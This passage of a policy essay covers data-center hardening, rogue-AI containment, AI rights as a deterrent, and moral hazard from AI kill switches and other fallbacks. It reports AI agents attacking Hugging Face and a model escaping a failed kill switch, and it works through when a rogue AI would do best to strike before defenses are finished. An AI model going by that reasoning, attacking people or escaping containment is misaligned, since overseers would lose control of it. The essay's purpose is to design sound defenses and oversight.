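Protecting data centers from sabotage would remove the milder ways of stopping an AI project but leave the most violent one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A government that could previously have secretly sabotaged a training run would have to choose between bombing the site and doing nothing.

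Mazarr still recommends hardening data centers, dispersing them, and promising not to attack other countries' AI projects. The disagreement is partly about which Cold War target a data center most resembles. Protecting a data center weakens deterrence if it is like a city, whose exposure discourages its owner from reckless behavior. But if it is like a missile silo, which its owner might feel pressure to use before losing it, protection gives leaders time to wait. A large AI data center could resemble both, because it might train a system that threatens rivals and also run the software that defends the country.

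Mazarr's case is stronger if AI advances gradually and unevenly, as he expects, so that no single breakthrough lets one country dominate. But if AI improved as quickly as Christiano thinks possible, a rival might not be willing to wait and see.

Mueller also lists the opposite approach, in which the United States would try to reassure China by deliberately leaving its own AI infrastructure vulnerable. But criminals, terrorists and other countries could exploit the same weaknesses.

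Hardening could also make it more difficult to contain a rogue AI. Buried cables, several power supplies and armed guards make a building harder to shut down, both for an enemy and for police if the operator refuses to cooperate. Governments that pay for such protection could require a manual shutdown control inside the building and guarantee the authorities the right to enter and use it.

### AGI Rideout

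In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly improving AI weapons. The strategy does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond.

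In the first-strike illustration, this approach would reduce *S*, the loss from being struck first, without reducing *F*, the loss from starting a war. If *S* falls from 100 to 40 while *F* stays at 90, striking first is worse than waiting, even if an attack is certain. Spare data centers in several regions would have roughly this effect if they let the country keep working after sabotage but gave it no new way to disarm anyone.

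Weapons that counter an adversary's AI are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. A program that stops hostile drones might protect a city from a surprise attack, or protect an invading army from resistance. The adversary would have to guess which use the program's owner intended, and could respond with more drones.

The same distinction applies to preparing society for a rogue AI. Food stockpiles and hospital generators are like permanent shelters. They would help a country that struck first, but they are unlikely to signal that an attack is coming. Suddenly disconnecting a country's networks is more like an evacuation. China could see an American shutdown as a sign that the United States was about to launch a cyberattack and wanted to avoid retaliation. Nuclear detonations intended to disable an AI would look far worse. Governments could reduce the risk of being misread by telling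 each other about their emergency plans in advance and using a hotline when they carried them out.

### Would containment deter a rogue AI?

A rogue AI might also react to people's defenses. Gruetzemacher argues that a credible threat of containment could deter an AI that weighs its chances of success. Such a threat might not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, many of which recognized that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway.

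An AI that plans ahead might respond to such a threat by acting sooner or by hiding. Gruetzemacher concedes that an AI that knows it will soon be replaced may take significant risks.

Defenses may be most likely to provoke an attack while they are still being built. Suppose an AI cares only about winning and would have a 10% chance of success if it struck today. It has a 50% chance of still running next year, when an attempt would have a 60% chance of success, so waiting gives it a 30% chance overall. If the government then announces defenses that will be ready next year and will cut any attempt's chance of success by three quarters, waiting gives the AI only a 7.5% chance, and it does better to strike now. If those defenses already worked today, striking now would have a 2.5% chance of success, compared with 7.5% for waiting, and the AI would do better to wait.

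Governments should therefore finish defenses before publicizing them where they can, or install them in stages that each work immediately. Complete secrecy would be hard to maintain for a program involving thousands of companies and would give up any deterrent effect. Officials could disclose their ability to isolate data centers but not which ones they would isolate first.

### Giving an AI something to lose

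In this example, good defenses only persuade the AI to wait, because it gains nothing from peace. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein address this problem in their 2024 paper "AI Rights for Human Safety". They model people and a capable misaligned AI as two players with conflicting goals. Each can leave the other alone or attack. People attack by switching the AI off or retraining it to want something else, and the AI attacks by taking power away from people.

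The numbers below are invented to illustrate the structure of the game, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes:

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 3, AI 3 | People 0, AI 4 |
| **People attack** | People 4, AI 0 | People 1, AI 1 |

People and the AI each score one point more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by leaving each other alone. Salib and Goldstein argue that today's law pushes people and AI toward this prisoner's dilemma, because an AI is property that its owner may switch off at any time.

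They propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think a promise not to switch an AI off would not be enough, because people could easily break it. Trade gives both sides a continuing reason to keep the peace. Let *d* be the chance that the two sides will deal with each other again after each round, and suppose any attack leads to permanent conflict. Keeping the peace is then worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while attacking is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Peace is at least as good as attacking for both sides when *d* is one-third or more.

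That calculation assumes that the victim survives to fight back. An AI might hope to win outright, so its chance of winning also matters. Suppose the AI values winning at 4, being defeated or switched off at 0, and living in peace at 3 if people let it keep running. If it is sure that they will, attacking is the better choice only when its chance of winning is above 75%. If it expects a 90% chance of being switched off, peace is worth only 0.3, and attacking is the better choice when its chance of winning is above 7.5%. To deter the AI in the second case, containment would have to hold its chance of winning to a tenth of the level that is enough in the first.

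Trade and containment could therefore support each other, but they also conflict. An AI with its own bank account could rent computers to hide copies of itself, so responders would want to freeze that account early. A government that had promised to respect the AI's property might delay the freeze while it looked for proof of wrongdoing. Trade also requires people to have something the AI wants, as they would while it relied on their power stations and factories. An AI that had built its own might see little reason to keep trading.

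More modestly, developers could promise to store the weights of a system that accepts shutdown instead of deleting them. They already have reason to keep the weights for investigators, so the promise would require little extra from them, and it might make surrender more attractive to an AI that cares about running again. It would be a weaker incentive for an AI that cares about changing the world now, and nobody has shown that a capable AI would believe the promise.

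## The objection that fallbacks encourage recklessness

A fallback may change how the people it protects behave, even if no rival reacts to it. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because they expect protection from the consequences. With AI, the worry is that a company with a kill switch, or a government with stockpiled supplies, will allow a release it would otherwise have stopped.

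The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. Arrow, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), gave the example of a house fire. The owner can't control most of what causes a fire, but carelessness makes one more likely, and a few owners commit arson. Arrow still considered the case for insurance overwhelming. He noted that insurers limited the problem through coinsurance, which requires the customer to pay part of each bill.

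Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete insurance might not be best even for people who dislike risk. If other policyholders share the cost of a patient's extra treatment, the patient has little reason to hold back. Pauly called this a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior" (quoted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*). Arrow accepted the point. In *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, Arnott and Stiglitz define moral hazard to cover "explicit or implicit" insurance, so a shelter or an off switch can cause it without a formal insurance policy.

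Moral hazard occurs when, for example, a factory owner stops maintaining the sprinklers after buying fire insurance. It differs from an externality, which is a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. An owner who pollutes a river because only the towns downstream will suffer creates an externality, since the owner was never going to bear the harm. Moral hazard also differs from destabilization, which depends on how a rival reacts.

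### Enough shovels

The Office of Technology Assessment recorded a version of this objection to civil defense. Some observers feared that a vigorous program would lead people to see nuclear war as "survivable" rather than "unthinkable", and that this would make war more likely. Leaders might take more risks in a crisis, and a public that felt safe might let them.

The dispute became heated in the early 1980s because of an interview with Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official. Jones had been a missile planner at Boeing, which estimated that a well-run evacuation could limit Soviet deaths to 2%. He told Los Angeles Times reporter Robert Scheer that Americans could survive by digging a hole, covering it with doors and piling three feet of dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said, according to Time's (1982) review of Scheer's book *With Enough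 Shovels*.

Three feet of earth does block almost all fallout radiation, but it protects much less near an explosion. According to an obituary that Kelly excerpted on Truthdig, Jones also claimed that if the country used Soviet methods of protecting people and industry, it could recover in two to four years instead of a couple of generations.

A Senate subcommittee summoned Jones to explain. Time's *Dig a Hole* reports that the Pentagon first sent Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, who insisted that preparing for an attack didn't mean the government was doing any less to prevent one. Jones appeared later that month and said people had misinterpreted his remarks, but Scheer said he had the interview on tape.

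Perle had given critics some support. Peace Calendar quotes him as saying that he worried less about an actual nuclear exchange than about how the nuclear balance affected "our willingness to take risks in local situations". If a bad balance makes a government timid, protection that improves the balance could make it bolder. The Defense Monitor's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) accused the administration of wanting this result. It argued that officials hoped to reduce Americans' horror of nuclear war by preparing them to survive it, so that the United States could intimidate the Soviet Union again. The article also argued that nuclear weapons could easily overcome civil defense, so it was warning about a false sense of safety.

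The public did not become complacent. Strobe Talbott, who reviewed Scheer's book for Time, observed that officials' talk of winnable nuclear war had drawn new voters to the campaign for a nuclear freeze. About 250 books on nuclear weapons were available in 1982, more than ten times as many as a decade earlier. Talbott also thought Scheer had wrongly implied that earlier governments never planned to fight a nuclear war. He believed any government that relies on deterrence needs a credible answer for what it will do if deterrence fails.

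This is decent evidence against the idea that civil defense makes voters complacent, at least when officials promote it so clumsily. It is much weaker evidence about leaders, who make their decisions in private.

### What the CIA concluded about Soviet leaders

American intelligence agencies had studied whether civil defense was making Soviet leaders bolder. National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977), a secret memo, summarized their 350-page draft. They had estimated Soviet losses if the United States fired 2,200 weapons at economic targets:

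| Time to prepare | Deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50 to 70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2 to 3 days | 15 to 20 million | 50 million |
| Over 7 days | 5 to 10 million | 20 million |

The memo predicted that both "the alarmists and the relaxers" would find support in the study. Anyone who read only the bottom row might conclude that Soviet leaders could accept the losses from a war. Those leaders were also better protected than anyone else. The public version, CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), reports that the country probably had shelter space for virtually all of its 110,000 leading officials, but for only 10% to 20% of city residents. Even with only a few hours' warning, a large share of the leadership would probably have survived.

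The agency nevertheless did not believe that these defenses would make Soviet leaders knowingly run a greater risk of nuclear attack, mainly because those leaders could not be confident that the defenses would work. There was no evidence that any large city had practiced an evacuation. The estimates also assumed that American forces would stay on ordinary alert while Soviet cities emptied, which was unlikely. A larger attack, or one that caught people on the roads, would have killed many more. Soviet industry would have suffered massive damage no matter how much warning it had.

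The CIA could estimate the cost of three parts of the program, which came to about 400 million rubles in 1976, less than 1% of Soviet defense spending. Leaders who planned to rely on civil defense in a war they had chosen would probably have spent more. The CIA's conclusion was an untested judgment about what Soviet leaders thought, but it fits Geist's later archival finding that Soviet officials lost faith in their own program.

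### How much extra risk cancels a fallback?

A fallback backfires if people respond to it by taking so much extra risk that the expected damage rises. Let *p* be the chance of a failure and *D* the damage it would do, so the expected damage is *p* × *D*. A fallback removes a share *s* of the damage, and the chance of failure rises to *q*. The expected damage is now *q* × (1 − *s*) × *D*, which is higher than before only if

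*q*/*p* > 1/(1 − *s*)

A fallback that halves the damage from each failure increases the expected damage overall only if it makes failures more than twice as likely. If it removes only a tenth of the damage, failures need to become only about 11% more likely for the fallback to do more harm than good.

With a week's warning, Soviet civil defense would have cut casualties from 120 million to 20 million. The program would therefore have raised expected casualties only if it made Soviet leaders more than six times as likely to start or stumble into a war. Other analysts put the benefit much lower. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1978 study by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which found that blast shelters might cut deaths by only a fifth, and that the United States could offset even this by aiming more weapons. At that level of protection, shelters would raise expected deaths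 if they made war over 25% more likely.

An overrated fallback is the most dangerous kind, because people respond to the protection they think they have. Suppose they believe a fallback removes a share *b* of the damage, and take just enough extra risk to cancel that benefit. The chance of failure is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *b*), and the expected damage by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*):

| Believed share removed | True share removed | Expected damage, compared with no fallback |
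|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Unchanged |
| 50% | 10% | 80% higher |
| 10% | 50% | 44% lower |

Few people would respond this strongly, but even a weaker response to an overrated fallback can do harm. If people took half as much extra risk, expected damage in the second row would still rise by 35%. In September 2026, OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed to stop a model that had escaped. Anyone who had approved a risky experiment because of that switch would have been in the situation the second row describes.

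Unrecoverable failures make the objection stronger for AI. Suppose nine out of ten failures are recoverable and do one unit of damage each, while the tenth is unrecoverable and does 100. Ten failures then do 109 units of damage on average. A fallback that halves the damage from every recoverable failure cuts that total to 104.5 units, so it increases the expected damage if it makes failures more than about 4.3% more likely. Officials who considered only the recoverable failures would think the fallback was worthwhile even if it nearly doubled the chance of failure.

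Preparation can still be worthwhile in such a world only if it barely changes the chance of failure. Whether it does depends on how strongly people respond to protection, which researchers have studied most closely in drivers.

### Seat belts and race cars

In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts and other safety features in new cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence consistent with drivers taking more risks afterward. In a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that the rules seemed to cause more accidents but less harmful ones, so the number of drivers killed stayed the same. That outcome is exactly at the threshold of the backfire condition.

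Later researchers mostly agreed that drivers take more risks when they are better protected, but found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask a student to redo, though he notes that his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the effect.

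In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav tested whether wearing a seat belt makes drivers careless. If it does, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as belt use rises, since belts can't protect them. The study found no significant increase in data from every US state between 1983 and 1997. Some earlier studies had found one, probably because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which makes belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government had expected more than 5,500.

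The evidence is mixed. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most car safety studies can't measure changes in driving at all, because crash tests put nobody in danger and police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash. They consider statewide totals, which Cohen and Einav used, more reliable for the few questions such data can answer. Their earlier paper with Fred Mannering, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. It also counted most previous tests as finding some offsetting behavior.

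Racing drivers are a clearer case, because they became more reckless when they had better protection and were still much safer. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* reports that after NASCAR drivers began wearing head and neck restraints, they had more accidents per race, but serious injuries almost disappeared.

Laboratory studies suggest that a seat belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash. At 45%, the risk of a crash would have to rise by more than 80% before belted passengers were worse off. Pedestrians get no protection from seat belts, so any increase in crashes harms them. AI fallbacks could have a similarly unequal effect. If one country has stockpiles and backup systems and its companies release riskier models as a result, countries without these safeguards face more danger with no added protection.

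### Cooling the planet instead of cutting emissions

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space. Many climate researchers worry that merely discussing it will weaken support for cutting emissions. Geoengineering resembles the AI case more closely than driving does, because the fallback is largely untested and voters, companies and governments decide how much risk to take.

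Experiments have found little sign of the effect among the public. *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect*, a study of about 340,000 people on Facebook, tested whether messages about geoengineering changed their willingness to engage with a large environmental charity. It mostly found no change in either direction, except when the messages used extreme framings or messengers. *Balanced Messaging About Solar Geoengineering Does Not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for support for emissions cuts.

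SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* reports that a few studies have found people become keener to cut emissions after hearing about geoengineering, perhaps because such a drastic proposal makes the problem seem more serious. But it cautions that individual attitudes reveal little about how companies and industry groups would behave. An oil company has a financial reason to promote geoengineering as a substitute for cutting emissions, which most survey respondents lack. AI developers are in a position more like the oil company's.

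### Safety and speed

Economists have built models of how AI developers might trade safety for speed. In a 2022 paper, Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues found that research that makes AI safer could leave the world in more danger if developers use the improvement to build more powerful systems and the extra power adds more risk than the research removed.

In a 2023 model by Mckay Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, competing developers divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them win. Raising the price of computing power made similar developers safer only if performance grew faster with spending than safety did. If one developer was much more concerned about safety than its rivals, subsidizing that developer was usually better for overall safety than subsidizing the rivals. The results describe simplified companies and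 depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. Still, the two papers together show that measures meant to improve safety can fail or backfire.

In a simpler example with invented numbers, a developer can either test a new model fully or cut the tests short and beat a rival to market. A failure would do $100 billion of damage, and the developer would have to pay for all of it.

| | Chance of failure | Gain from release | Expected profit, no fallback | Expected profit if a fallback halves the damage |
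|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing | 1% | $10 billion | $9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Short testing | 5% | $13 billion | $8 billion | $10.5 billion |

Without the fallback, the developer tests fully, and the expected damage is $1 billion. With it, the developer cuts the tests short, which makes failures five times as likely. The expected damage rises to $2.5 billion, even though the fallback works perfectly and halves the average damage per failure.

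Suppose the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage. Short testing is then more profitable even without a fallback, with an expected profit of $12.5 billion against $9.9 billion for longer testing. Adding the fallback doesn't change the developer's decision, but it halves the expected damage from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. A fallback can't make a company much more reckless if the company never expected to pay for a disaster. If AI developers would bear little of the cost of a catastrophe, as seems likely, the externality is a bigger problem than moral hazard.

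The risk of recklessness also depends on the kind of fallback. A developer's own kill switch or rollback system protects its revenue and reputation, so it could easily influence the decision to release a model. A national measure such as Switzerland's grain stores seems much less likely to make a company shorten its tests. Governments are more likely to respond to national measures. Jackson's argument that resilience gives a country a competitive advantage could encourage leaders to adopt AI faster.

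### Has a fallback ever changed a release decision?

Developers have argued for releasing models to learn from them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI favored "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It argued that gradual releases would let society adapt while the stakes were still fairly low, and would help the company learn about problems its tests had missed. OpenAI added that it might change this policy if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

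This strategy relies on being able to correct mistakes. It makes sense for a flattering chatbot that the developer can replace in a day, but much less sense for published weights, which nobody can recall, or for an AI that behaves well until it can defeat attempts to correct it.

There is little direct evidence that having a fallback has led a company to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. When OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, despite some testers' doubts, it could easily reverse the release, but it attributed its decision to good test results and positive reactions from users. Companies' plans for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe show that they take the possibility seriously, but not that the plans have made them bolder. People may also take more risks when they feel protected without realizing it, and a company would have little reason to record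 that it released a model because it could always switch it off.

The July 2026 incident may be the nearest example of a fallback encouraging recklessness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for a test, and the test environment failed to contain the agents. A team that trusts its containment will be more willing to remove other protections. But OpenAI had a good reason to run the test, since it needed to know what the models could do before releasing anything like them. The lesson is mainly about overrating containment, and it would apply even if OpenAI was right to run the test.

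### Keeping fallbacks from encouraging risk

Insurers have dealt with moral hazard for more than a century by making customers bear part of the loss, inspecting their property and refusing to cover some risks. Most remedies for the same problem in AI are versions of these.

Liability would make developers pay for more of the damage they cause. In the example, a developer with no fallback tests fully if it pays for all the damage, but not if it pays for a tenth. However, a court can't collect $1 trillion from a company worth less than that, or collect anything after a final failure. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use smaller incidents to charge developers for the catastrophes they risked. If an AI did $20 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the court could add $1 billion in punitive damages for that risk. Judges would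 have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and experts would disagree widely about it.

Weil would also have developers carry liability insurance. This would again encourage recklessness unless insurers left developers with part of the cost, as in Arrow's coinsurance, and checked the developers' safety practices before setting premiums.

Liability isn't enough by itself, because the developer in the example was fully liable and still cut its tests short once it had a fallback. A rule requiring the developer to ignore the fallback when comparing its options, and so to assume that a failure would do the full $100 billion of damage, would lead it to choose full testing. With both full testing and the fallback in place, the expected damage would fall to $500 million, the lowest figure in any version of the example.

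Such a rule could be too strict for a fallback that works. A developer that can reliably reverse a harmless kind of mistake should be allowed to take that into account, or it will delay useful products for no benefit. A reasonable compromise is to count a fallback only as far as realistic tests support it, and to give an untested one no weight.

Publishing the tests would help outsiders notice when a company had overrated its fallback. Even if a shutdown system works in 20 drills out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 successful drills in a row. Drills with a cooperative model would also not show how the system performs against a model that is trying to defeat it, so some of the tests should use a model trained to resist. Companies could publish the results without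 revealing details that would help an AI evade the system.

The people who approve a release should also be separate from those who run the fallback. An emergency team that reports to the head of product may feel pressure to say it can handle anything. If the team reported to the board or a regulator, it could disclose a failed drill without being blamed for delaying the launch.
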